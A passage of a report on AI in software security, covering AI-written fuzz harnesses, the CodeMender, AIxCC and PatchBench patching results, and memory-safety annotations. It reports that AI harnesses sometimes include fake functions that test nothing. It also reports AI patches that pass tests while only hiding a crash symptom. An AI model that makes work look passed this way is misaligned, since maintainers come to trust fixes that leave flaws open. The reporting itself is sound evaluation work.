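| Mandiant's agents | Tens of thousands | Findings, of which 12 have CVE numbers so far |
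| Unit 42 | 14,090 | Previously unknown flaws in 3,915 projects, by the company's own count |

Google fixed more security bugs in those two Chrome releases than in the previous 23 combined, and it credits AI with driving the surge. But the total includes bugs that outside researchers reported and that fuzzers found, so it measures how fast Google is repairing Chrome rather than how many flaws its agents discovered.

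Mandiant's tens of thousands of findings have led to dozens of flaws in browser extensions and open-source projects that merit a CVE number. The rest aren't necessarily false alarms. Some may be duplicates or trivial, and flaws in a company's private code often get no public number. In one investigation into the theft of a company's source code, Mandiant's agents found over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in the code within two days. Those flaws might never appear in a public catalog, but finding them was urgent because the thieves could have searched the same code.

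Vulnerability counts don't measure severity. A flaw that freezes a program counts the same as one that gives an attacker control of a hospital's network. Google followed standard practice in withholding the severity of Big Sleep's first 20 finds because the developers had not yet fixed them. It has not published a detailed severity breakdown for PageBreak's 500 either. There is some evidence that AI finds serious flaws. In September 2026, Kovacs reported on a Google analysis in which AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to enable remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Models may be good at finding such flaws, or researchers may point models at software where such flaws are likely, or publicize the worst ones.

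Security teams now get large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, which they call "AI slop". Validators like PageBreak's are a good answer, but Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, notes that designing one involves a tradeoff between false reports and missed flaws. A validator that requires strong proof will reject some real flaws that the agent can't demonstrate. Some flaws are also easier to prove than others. A crash is unmistakable, but whether a clerk should be able to open a certain patient's file depends on what the hospital intended. A near-zero rate of false alarms for XSS is therefore little evidence of how well a validator would handle flaws that depend on intent.

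When an expert checks every report, the published count of flaws reflects the work of both the agent and the expert. Twenty real flaws out of 25 candidates would suggest that the agent needed little help, while 20 out of 2,000 would mean that the expert did much of the work. Google did not say how many candidates were checked for Big Sleep's first batch. More candidates also take longer to review. Checking one Chrome report used to take a person between 5 and more than 30 minutes, and at 15 minutes each, 10,000 findings would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Google has since automated much of this checking for Chrome, which had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. A volunteer maintainer probably has no comparable system.

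Even an accurate count of the flaws found in a program doesn't show how much safer it has become unless we also know how many it had. Finding 500 exploitable flaws would greatly improve the security of a program that had 600, but would barely hinder an attacker if it had 50,000. Unit 42's 14,090 new flaws, more than three per project, suggest that there were many to find. Chrome's total for 2026 suggests the same. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put it at over 1,800 fixes by late July, including 370 in the latest release. At that point there was no sign that Google was running out of bugs to fix.

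Outside researchers also keep finding flaws in Google's services. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* describes a researcher who used AI to search the company's programming interfaces and says he earned half a million dollars in rewards. PageBreak's count doesn't include these flaws, though it was mostly looking for a different kind and did not necessarily miss them.

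Researchers can measure an agent's true success rate by planting flaws in a program and counting how many it finds, and Mandiant has tested its agents on such code. But the rate covers only flaws that someone thought of planting, so it leaves out flaws like the 13-year-old Chrome bug, which survived because nobody had thought of it.

Another approach, which ecologists use to count fish, is to compare two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first team has found a quarter of the second team's flaws. If that quarter is typical, its 100 flaws are about a quarter of the total, so the program has around 400 flaws, and about 240 of them are still unfound. In practice, two teams using similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

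That overlap helps societal readiness, though. Defenders need to find only the flaws that attackers would find, not all 400, and they are more likely to do so if both sides use similar models. Their success still depends partly on luck, because a model finds different flaws on different runs. An attacker's first run may find a flaw that the defender's first ten missed.

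## Fuzz harnesses written by language models

Big Sleep chooses where in the code to look. In another Google project from the same period, the language model only writes the fuzz harnesses that maintainers rarely have time to write, and a conventional fuzzer searches for bugs.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of a program each input runs and use the record to decide what to try next. With the photo library from earlier, the process would go like this:

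1. The fuzzer starts with a few example files, such as ordinary photos.
2. It copies one and changes the copy at random, perhaps by flipping some bits or repeating a chunk.
3. It runs the library on the altered file and records which code ran.
4. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the examples. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. It goes back to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

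Random bytes almost never form a valid photo. But when a file happens to pass the library's first check, the fuzzer builds on it to find one that passes the next, and so gradually reaches code deeper in the library.

Many memory errors don't crash the program. A 70-byte caption would overwrite six bytes beyond the 64 the library had set aside, but the library would keep running normally if those six bytes held nothing important. Developers therefore usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program when it touches one.

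### OSS-Fuzz and the code it misses

Google has run its free OSS-Fuzz service since 2016. A project supplies harnesses and build instructions, and Google continuously fuzzes the project's code and reports the crashes. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service had helped projects find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

Google estimated in 2023 that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of the average project's code. A fuzzer tests only code that its harness calls, directly or indirectly. Running it for longer helps less and less. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the running time added about the same amount.

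Some code stays out of reach however long the fuzzer runs. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a widely used compression library. A harness called the main compression function but never the function that attaches an optional header, so no input from the fuzzer could trigger the code that writes the header's contents. Reaching that code required a different harness.

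### How OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes a harness

OSS-Fuzz-Gen is Google's open-source system for generating the missing harnesses. In 2023 the model only drafted a harness and fixed errors that stopped it from compiling. By the time of Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), it could do most of what a developer would do:

1. An analysis tool picks out functions that existing harnesses barely reach.
2. The system gives the model the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output), its source code, and other code that calls it. Without these details, the model is more likely to make them up.
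3. The system compiles the draft and returns any errors to the model. One draft used a data type that didn't exist in the library, and the model corrected it.
4. The system runs the harness briefly. An immediate crash suggests that the harness is wrong. A harness for SQLite crashed because it tried to open data in a table that didn't exist, so the model added a command to create the table.
5. The system runs the harness for longer and measures how much new code it reaches. In the later version that Amusuo and colleagues describe, an agent studies the result and suggests how to reach more.
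6. A model examines each crash and decides whether the library or the harness is at fault. In a test of the compression library Snappy, it correctly blamed the harness, which had released some memory too early.

The cycle ends when the system finds a real bug, stops gaining coverage or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Step 6 is harder than it sounds. Here is a correct harness for the photo library. The fuzzer calls it again and again, each time with new bytes in `data`:

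```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    photo *p = photo_open(data, size);  // parse the bytes as a photo
    if (p != NULL) {                    // NULL means "not a valid photo"
        photo_make_thumbnail(p);
        photo_close(p);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

And here is a typical faulty one, from a model that was asked to test the thumbnail function:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
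    photo_make_thumbnail((photo *)data);  // these bytes are not a photo object
    return 0;
}
```

The thumbnail function needs a photo that `photo_open` has already checked and prepared. If it gets raw bytes instead, it treats some of them as memory addresses and crashes. The crash report points to a line inside the library, so the crash looks like a library bug, but the mistake is in the harness, because no sensible program would skip `photo_open`. Amusuo and colleagues show the same mistake in a harness for LibRaw, a real library that reads photos from digital cameras.

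OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to this because it targets functions deep inside a program, which usually rely on other code to check their input first. Existing harnesses also tend to miss these functions.

### Google's results in 2023 and 2024

In Google's first trial, described in August 2023, model-written harnesses raised line coverage (the share of a program's lines that run at least once) from 38% to 69% in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same, and that covering every OSS-Fuzz project by hand would take years. Tinyxml2 seems to have had the largest gain, since gains across the trial ranged from 1.5 to 31 percentage points.

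A harness from the same trial also helped the fuzzer find CVE-2022-3602, the OpenSSL flaw, in code that no harness had reached before. The flaw was already public, so this was only a sign that wider coverage could have caught it.

By November 2024, according to Google, the system had added over 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. The best known, CVE-2024-9143, caused OpenSSL to write outside the memory it should use, which could crash an application or let an attacker run code, but The Hacker News (2024) gives its severity score as only 4.3 out of 10. Google reported the flaw on September 16, and a fix came out on October 16. Google believes the flaw had been there for about two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

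Twenty-six is a small number compared with the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years, but these flaws had survived hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Google expected to find more among the results it hadn't yet checked, but the count seems to have grown slowly. Amusuo and colleagues, who include Google engineers, put the total at 30 bugs and vulnerabilities in October 2025, though their figure may have been out of date. False crashes, the problem they set out to solve, could also have been holding the system back.

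### False crashes and fake functions

Amusuo and colleagues ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,555 functions from 336 projects in the summer of 2025. The system itself classified about 70% of the crashes as caused by errors in the harnesses.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an agent that works out how a function should be called before the model writes the harness, which reduced crashes by only 3% to 8%. The second was an agent that checks whether the program could ever cause a crash already attributed to the library in normal use. It rejected 57% to 65% of those crashes, which would save maintainers a lot of work if its analyses were right. But when the researchers reviewed 20 of them by hand, they considered only 10 reliable, so the agent may well be discarding real bugs.

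Even a correct rejection can be debatable. In one case, the library function did have a bug, but the program the agent examined always checked its input before calling the function. Another program that called the function without that check might still be vulnerable.

Harnesses can also fail without crashing. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model couldn't work out how to call a function, it sometimes wrote a fake one into the harness. These harnesses compiled and ran but tested nothing in the library. When the researchers gave DeepSeek's model very little information about the code, 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed the usual checks contained fake functions.

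Yang and colleagues then built a system that rejects such harnesses and gives the model better tools for searching the code. They tested it on 243 functions, each from a different project. Within three attempts, it produced a valid harness for 87% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions, compared with about 55% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. In an hour of fuzzing, three quarters of the harnesses increased coverage of the intended function, though one in eight never reached it. False alarms remained a problem. In a search for bugs in 11 libraries, the system found 15 real bugs and reported 43 false ones.

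### Newer harness generators

By 2026, researchers had reduced the false alarms considerably. FuzzAgent, a system from Lyu and colleagues, builds the library, writes harnesses and investigates crashes by inspecting the program's memory when they occur. It found 102 new bugs in 20 libraries and raised 26 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 20%. In the same comparison, three earlier research tools had rates between 94% and almost 100%. Using the language model cost an average of $3.17 per library.

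FuzzAgent also covered 45% more branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code) than the human-written harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen covered about half as many as those harnesses. Part of the remaining error seems to come from the model rather than the method. When the researchers switched to a newer model, coverage rose by 18%, and the new model recognized 14 of 20 earlier false alarms as harness errors.

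Researchers mostly publish tests of their own tools, and the results don't always hold up later. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) introduced PromptFuzz and reported that 33 of the tool's 49 crashes were real bugs and that it covered 1.61 times as many branches as OSS-Fuzz. In the 2026 comparison, only 5 of PromptFuzz's 89 candidate bugs were real. Its lead over OSS-Fuzz was about 14% on the 15 libraries that every tool could handle. The libraries had changed by then, and maintainers had presumably fixed the easier bugs, but the drop is still large.

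Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, made a more direct comparison with human work. Their system, QuartetFuzz, attacks each harness with inputs designed to expose its mistakes before any real fuzzing begins. They removed 100 human-written harnesses from their projects and had three AI systems write replacements, all with the same model:

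| Harnesses | Usable, out of 100 | Average line coverage | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100 | 17.7% | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | $2.43 |

Coverage is low throughout because each run lasted ten minutes and began without example files. The human harnesses were a demanding standard because the researchers chose ones without known faults. However, these harnesses are public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

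In real use, QuartetFuzz produced 42 bug reports for 23 projects. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2, and had not yet answered 11. Sheng and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, which assumes that all 11 unanswered reports are real bugs. Among the 31 answered reports, the rate was 6.5%.

Those last few percentage points matter because maintainers have already seen too many bad reports. When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-generated harnesses and bug reports to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58% never replied and 10% refused. Those who replied worried mainly about false alarms from earlier automated tools.

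### From coverage to security

Fuzzers tend to find more bugs as they reach more code, so coverage is a reasonable guide to where a project needs new harnesses. It is much weaker evidence that the covered code is safe. A photo with a 20-byte caption runs the line that copies the caption, so that line counts as covered, but the bug appears only when the caption is longer than 64 bytes. Something similar happened with cJSON, a library for reading data files, when an AI-written harness found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already tested.

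Even harnesses written by experienced developers may be faulty, too. Sheng and colleagues checked 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running and found errors in 53; maintainers confirmed 45 of these. After they repaired one harness for OpenCV, an image-analysis library, it covered almost eleven times as much code. An OpenSSL harness had been calling functions in the wrong order, and once they fixed it, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in the library for more than 25 years. A project can apparently be on OSS-Fuzz for years while some of its harnesses test very little.

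Logic errors are a bigger gap. If software lets a clerk open the wrong patient's file, it doesn't crash or trigger a sanitizer. A developer can write a harness that checks for wrong behavior, for instance by saving a photo, reopening it and comparing it with the original, but Google's pipeline mostly tests for crashes. Better harnesses therefore help most with memory errors in languages such as C and C++.

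### Fuzzing alongside AI agents

Fuzzing still seems useful alongside agents that read code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep, one such agent, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Such counts tend to underestimate the overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on flaws reported since 2023, which put it at about 60%. On either figure, each method could find many flaws that the other couldn't, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison is weaker evidence about small libraries, which rarely have a fuzzer as specialized as Fuzzilli, and it didn't involve model-written harnesses.

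Harnesses are also cheap to reuse. Once a project has paid a few dollars for one, it can run the harness after every code change for only the price of computer time, whereas an agent has to read the code again each time. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes projects repeatedly, often caught bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly. The same harness can later help check whether a patch has removed a crash.

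A reused harness needs upkeep because a change to the library can stop it from building. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds in which 91,240, or more than 9%, failed. For a volunteer maintainer, a model that repairs old harnesses could be as useful as one that writes new ones.

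## AI agents that write security patches

An AI patching agent edits a program's source code to remove a vulnerability, usually starting from an input that makes the program crash. Google's main agent is CodeMender, a research project in 2025 that became a product in 2026. The best agents can now stop nearly every crash they are given, but they remove the underlying flaw much less often, and ordinary tests may not detect that the flaw remains.

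### Correct and plausible patches

A correct patch removes the vulnerability without changing what the program is supposed to do. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two conditions that a computer can check. All inputs that used to trigger the flaw must run without a memory error, and every legitimate input must give the same output as in a properly repaired program.

A plausible patch passes whatever tests someone happened to run, but fails one of these conditions. Here are three possible patches for the photo library, whose only test is the fuzzer's photo with a 200-byte caption:

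```c
// The flaw: there is room for 64 bytes, but length can be anything
memcpy(p->caption, text, length);

// Patch A
if (length > 64) return NULL;      // reject the photo
memcpy(p->caption, text, length);

// Patch B
if (length > 128) return NULL;
memcpy(p->caption, text, length);

// Patch C
p->caption[0] = '\0';              // never copy the caption at all
```

All three patches stop the crash, but only Patch A is correct. With Patch B, an attacker can still exploit the bug using a 100-byte caption. Patch C is secure, but every photo loses its caption, and the maintainer may not find out until users complain.

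### How CodeMender works

Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe CodeMender as an agent that runs on Gemini's Deep Think reasoning models and has a large set of programming tools. Together with Google's later product documents, their account suggests roughly this process:

1. The agent reproduces the flaw. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the 2026 product builds the program and tries to exploit the flaw, optionally inside a sandbox on the customer's machine. This also weeds out false alarms.
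2. It looks for the root cause. A debugger and a code browser let it follow the program's steps backward from the crash. Static analysis traces where data could go, dynamic analysis records what happens when the program runs, and fuzzing can turn up other inputs that trigger the same flaw. The agent can also use an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For the photo library, a solver could prove that no caption gets past Patch A and still overflows, and could offer 100 bytes as a counterexample to Patch B.
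3. It writes a change to the code.
4. It tests the change. The program has to compile, and its regression tests, which check that existing features still work, have to pass. In differential testing, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results.
5. A language model acting as a judge compares the original code with the new code and looks for unintended changes in behavior. If it finds any, the agent revises the patch.
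6. A person reviews the result. In 2025, Google's researchers checked every patch before sending it to a project.

Step 2 is often the hardest because a program may crash far from the mistake in its code. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report showed a buffer overflow in the heap, the memory that a program requests while running, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file.

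A simplified example shows how a stack error could cause a memory overflow elsewhere in a program. XML marks each piece of data with an opening and a closing tag, and the program keeps a list, called a stack, of the tags that are still open. Suppose the program sometimes fails to remove a closed tag, leaving the stack too long. Much later, another function relies on the stack's length and writes past the end of a block of memory. The crash report names this second function, and a length check there would stop the crash, but the stack would still be wrong for every other function that uses it. In the real case, CodeMender used a debugger and a code search to trace the overflow back to the stack handling, and its final patch changed only a few lines.

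The judge in step 5 is useful but can make mistakes. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a study of Linux kernel crashes, compared a model judge's verdicts with human assessments of AI patches for 79 bugs and found that the two agreed about 90% of the time. The human assessors could compare each AI patch with the kernel developers' own patch. A newly discovered flaw has no finished patch to compare with, so CodeMender's judge has a harder task.

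### From 72 fixes to a product

In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes for open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. It is unclear how many the projects accepted, and Popa and Flynn give no count of rejections. They write in their announcement that they had "upstreamed" all 72, which usually means that a project has merged a change into its official code. But they later write that they had begun submitting patches and that projects had already accepted "many" of them.

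A maintainer's acceptance of a patch matters because the maintainer knows the code and has no stake in CodeMender's success. But a count of merged patches can include more than fixes. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports 37 merged patches from its own program for open-source projects, a total that includes new tests, scanning tools and features as well as fixes.

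Seventy-two fixes in six months is about three a week, few compared with the thousands of flaws that AI agents now find. It was still a large advance on Google's first work with AI patching, which fixed 15% of the fuzzing crashes in the company's own collection, according to Meta (2025). *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports that an outside research agent did better, producing plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past OSS-Fuzz flaws. The two collections of flaws were different, so the figures give only a rough idea of progress.

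By March 2026, Google was using the CodeMender agent on its own systems, including Chrome, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. In July it offered CodeMender to Google Cloud customers in a preview, which Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe as covering the whole process from scanning code to fixing it. The preview supports seven major programming languages or language families, including C/C++ and Python, and customers' developers must approve each patch before it goes into the code. It runs real exploits to confirm a flaw, while the research version relied more on code analysis, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. The preview is for testing and evaluation, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender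 Enters Preview* reports that its terms rule out production use.

A week later, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. Until then, projects had to write the fixes themselves. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that eligible reports now come with a patch. The service covers memory safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and Google withholds patches from any project whose rules restrict AI-written code. OSS-Fuzz seems a sensible place to start because it already supplies a real crash and a harness that can reproduce it.

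### Gemini Flash Cyber and CWE-Bench

CodeMender is a set of tools and instructions around a language model, so its patches depend partly on which model it uses. Cloud customers get Gemini 3.5 Flash by default. In July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version it had trained further to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities, but gave only governments and trusted partners access. Popa and Flynn (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that the model also wrote a completely reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's own services, which shows why the company was wary of releasing it widely.

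Google's published results for this model are nearly all about finding flaws. For example, given the same number of runs, it found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Google gave no comparable figure for patches.

That changed in September with the next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives two results for patching. The first is that the model solved 47.2% of the tasks in CWE-Bench, an outside benchmark, on its first attempt, while "a leading frontier model" solved 47.8%. With only 100 tasks, the gap is too small to show which model is better, and Google mainly emphasizes that its model costs much less to run.

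Collinear AI (2026) built CWE-Bench's tasks from known flaws in open-source software, covering 54 types of weakness. It altered them so that a model can't pass by remembering the published fix. In one task, a program has to cancel login tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in. Three of four leading agents repaired the places named in public descriptions of the flaw but missed one that Collinear had added, so they got no credit. This is a good test because an attacker needs only one place that the patch missed. At launch, 18 of the 100 tasks remained unsolved by any model.

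Scores then rose quickly. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon went first to vetted defenders in October. The model scored 71.0%, and Google DeepMind lists several rivals close behind, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0%. Gemini 4 Neon then scored 70.7% on a second version of the benchmark. Collinear may have changed some tasks since September, so better models may not explain all of the rise from 47%. The best models still fail on more than a quarter of the tasks.

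Google also reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best, much larger commercial models. Chrome is real, complicated software, and its security team is well placed to judge a patch. But the ratio doesn't show the success rate. The model might have fixed 26 flaws out of 100 while its rivals fixed 10, or 78 while they fixed 30. Google also doesn't name the rival models or explain how it treated refusals. It left newer rival models out of an earlier comparison on finding Chrome flaws because their safety guardrails made them refuse the work. If some rivals also refused to write patches, the ratio would partly reflect their guardrails.

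Flynn writes that defenders can now get "verified, deployment-ready patches in minutes" from CodeMender with this model. Its CWE-Bench score from the same month suggests this is true for some flaws but far from all.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The most detailed public test of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws so that these could not have been in any model's training data.

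DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

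The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the teams' code and the competition's records, counts 25 in ten projects. The teams patched 12 of them, just under half, compared with about 80% of the planted flaws they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches in the original count were for Java programs, and that the teams patched none of the six real flaws in C. With so few C flaws, this may be chance, but many of the memory errors in critical software occur in C code.

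DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the average cost of all successful tasks, including proving that a flaw exists and correctly judging someone else's bug report, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overestimates what one system would cost, because it includes all the searching and because seven teams were often working on the same flaws.

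The rankings only partly reflect patching skill. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the difference in scores came from how reliably the systems ran. The compiled files for one project, the network analyzer Wireshark, took up about a terabyte and probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 of the 63 when given each flaw and an input that triggered it.

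### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws all compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, but two security experts who reviewed them found that 20 (38%) were wrong. The rate was 46% for MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. The competition's two top-scoring systems had lower rates, at about 16% and 21%.

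Some of the faulty patches hid a symptom without fixing the cause. Several programs got stuck in an endless loop on certain files, and agents just limited the number of repetitions. Other patches fixed the security flaw but damaged a feature. One patch to an image library made the colors at the edges of pictures slightly wrong, which the library's tests didn't check. This might go unnoticed in a photo album, but it could be a serious problem for a hospital that uses the library to display scans.

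These agents ran on models from 2025. Shen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and hidden tests instead of experts. They took 213 flaws from the history of 32 C and C++ projects, moved each into a newer version of the program, and rewrote the surrounding code. They did this because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' published patches, so the models may have been recalling the answers.

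Each agent got the code, one crashing input and the crash report. The researchers then tried many related crashing inputs that the agent hadn't seen. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's tests, and compared the results with those from a correct patch. The table shows four of the 11 agents:

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped the related crashes | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
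| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, winner of the AI Cyber Challenge | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

A failed patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows what the hidden tests are for. The patch comes from the older benchmark, where the only test was one crashing input. Mruby translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, the translator is supposed to bundle them into a list. In one case it miscounted and left 15 values loose. The part that runs the instructions treated the first one as a list and read the wrong memory.

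Mruby's developers corrected the count in the translator. The AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the first value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere had no such check and could still read the wrong memory. Also, if the first of the 15 values happened to be a list, the new check passed, and mruby used that list's contents as if they were all 15 values. The program then continued with wrong data and no error message.

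This was the most common kind of failure. About half of Codex's patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check had only added a guard near the crash. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 a task increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. No agent fixed 67 of the 213 flaws.

Shen and colleagues deliberately made PatchBench hard by choosing only flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. About three in ten flaws in the older benchmark were like this, so an agent would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. The newest models may also have improved, as they did on CWE-Bench. The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying, because developers who test only the original crash would think their agent was nearly perfect.

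PatchBench didn't include CodeMender. The closest match in the table is OpenHands, an open-source agent, running CodeMender's default model. Google Cloud says that CodeMender's tools give better results than a language model alone. That is plausible, but the advantage may not last. Two other finalists from the AI Cyber Challenge solved 43% and 30% of the tasks when Shen and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol, well behind general-purpose agents with the same model. Some of the specialized systems had fixed procedures that made up for the weaknesses of older models but hindered newer ones.

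### The risk of new flaws

Automatic patching may add flaws as well as remove them. Zhang and colleagues found examples in the AI patches they reviewed. In one, the agent removed a line that released memory, so the program would use more and more of it. In another, a misplaced command prevented part of the program's encoding logic from ever running.

New memory errors seem to be fairly rare, though. In PatchBench, an average of 95.7% of patches passed a check for new memory errors on harmless inputs. Changes in behavior were much more common, and only about three quarters of patches gave the right output on those inputs. For a power company, a patch that changes what a program does without anyone noticing could be worse than the original flaw, which an attacker might never have found.

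Incomplete patches are risky because a maintainer who accepts one will probably close the bug report and stop looking for remaining flaws. The public patch also shows attackers where to search for whatever the agent missed.

Google responds that validation and human review catch bad patches before they do harm. Results from the AI Cyber Challenge give this some support. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again afterward, or have a model criticize the patch. CodeMender's tools allow similar checks, so its error rate may be closer to theirs than to Claude Code's 38%.

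But the strictest check in PatchBench needs a correct patch to compare with, and for a new flaw nobody has one. An agent can instead compare the patched program with the old one. That would expose Patch C, which deletes every caption. But in mruby, the old program sometimes gave wrong answers without crashing. A correct patch has to change those answers, so the comparison would flag it as a possible mistake. A manual review also found that about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every PatchBench check had left part of the flaw's cause in place.

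People who review AI-written patches need to know the program well, because some mistakes look reasonable to an outsider. In Wireshark, for example, AI patches confused the length stated in a data packet, which an attacker can fake, with the length the program has verified. Reviewing also takes time, and Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI patches have made more work for open-source developers than they saved. For now, Google's engineers personally review the patches that OSS-Fuzz sends out, but the company calls this a temporary measure for the beta phase. If the engineers stop while one patch in six is still wrong, maintainers will have to find the bad ones themselves.

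Human patches don't always work either, and Shen and colleagues found that some official fixes for the flaws they studied had not removed the cause. Human patches are also slow to arrive. The same paper cites a Project Zero figure that software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021. An imperfect patch that blocks a known attack within an hour could be very useful during those weeks, as long as the maintainer keeps the bug report open and someone keeps looking for the cause.

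## Removing whole classes of vulnerabilities

A vulnerability class is a group of flaws that come from the same kind of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A correct patch usually removes only one flaw, and AI has found so many bugs that many programs likely still contain plenty more. Some methods make a whole kind of mistake impossible, or at least much less harmful, in all the code they cover. Google DeepMind probably has such methods in mind when it lists "develop hardened software systems" among the cyber examples in Section 5.7.

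Memory errors are the usual target. Here is how the photo library might copy a caption:

```c
void set_caption(char *dest, const char *text, size_t length) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < length; i++)
        dest[i] = text[i];          // dest has room for only 64 bytes
}
```

In C, a pointer such as `dest` is just a memory address, with no record of how much space is available there, so nothing in the language stops the loop from writing a 65th byte. A patch would add a length check to this function, but someone would still have to check any other functions that copy data the same way, and a programmer may make the same mistake in a new one.

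Developers can instead have the compiler insert the missing check everywhere, use library code that already contains it, move to a language that requires it, or prove mathematically that no input can make the loop go too far. The later methods generally give stronger guarantees and take more work.

### Bounds annotations and libwebp

A bounds annotation is a note in the source code that tells the compiler how much memory a pointer may touch:

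```c
void set_caption(char *__counted_by(room) dest, size_t room,
                 const char *__counted_by(length) text, size_t length) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < length; i++)
        dest[i] = text[i];          // the compiler adds: if (i >= room) stop
}
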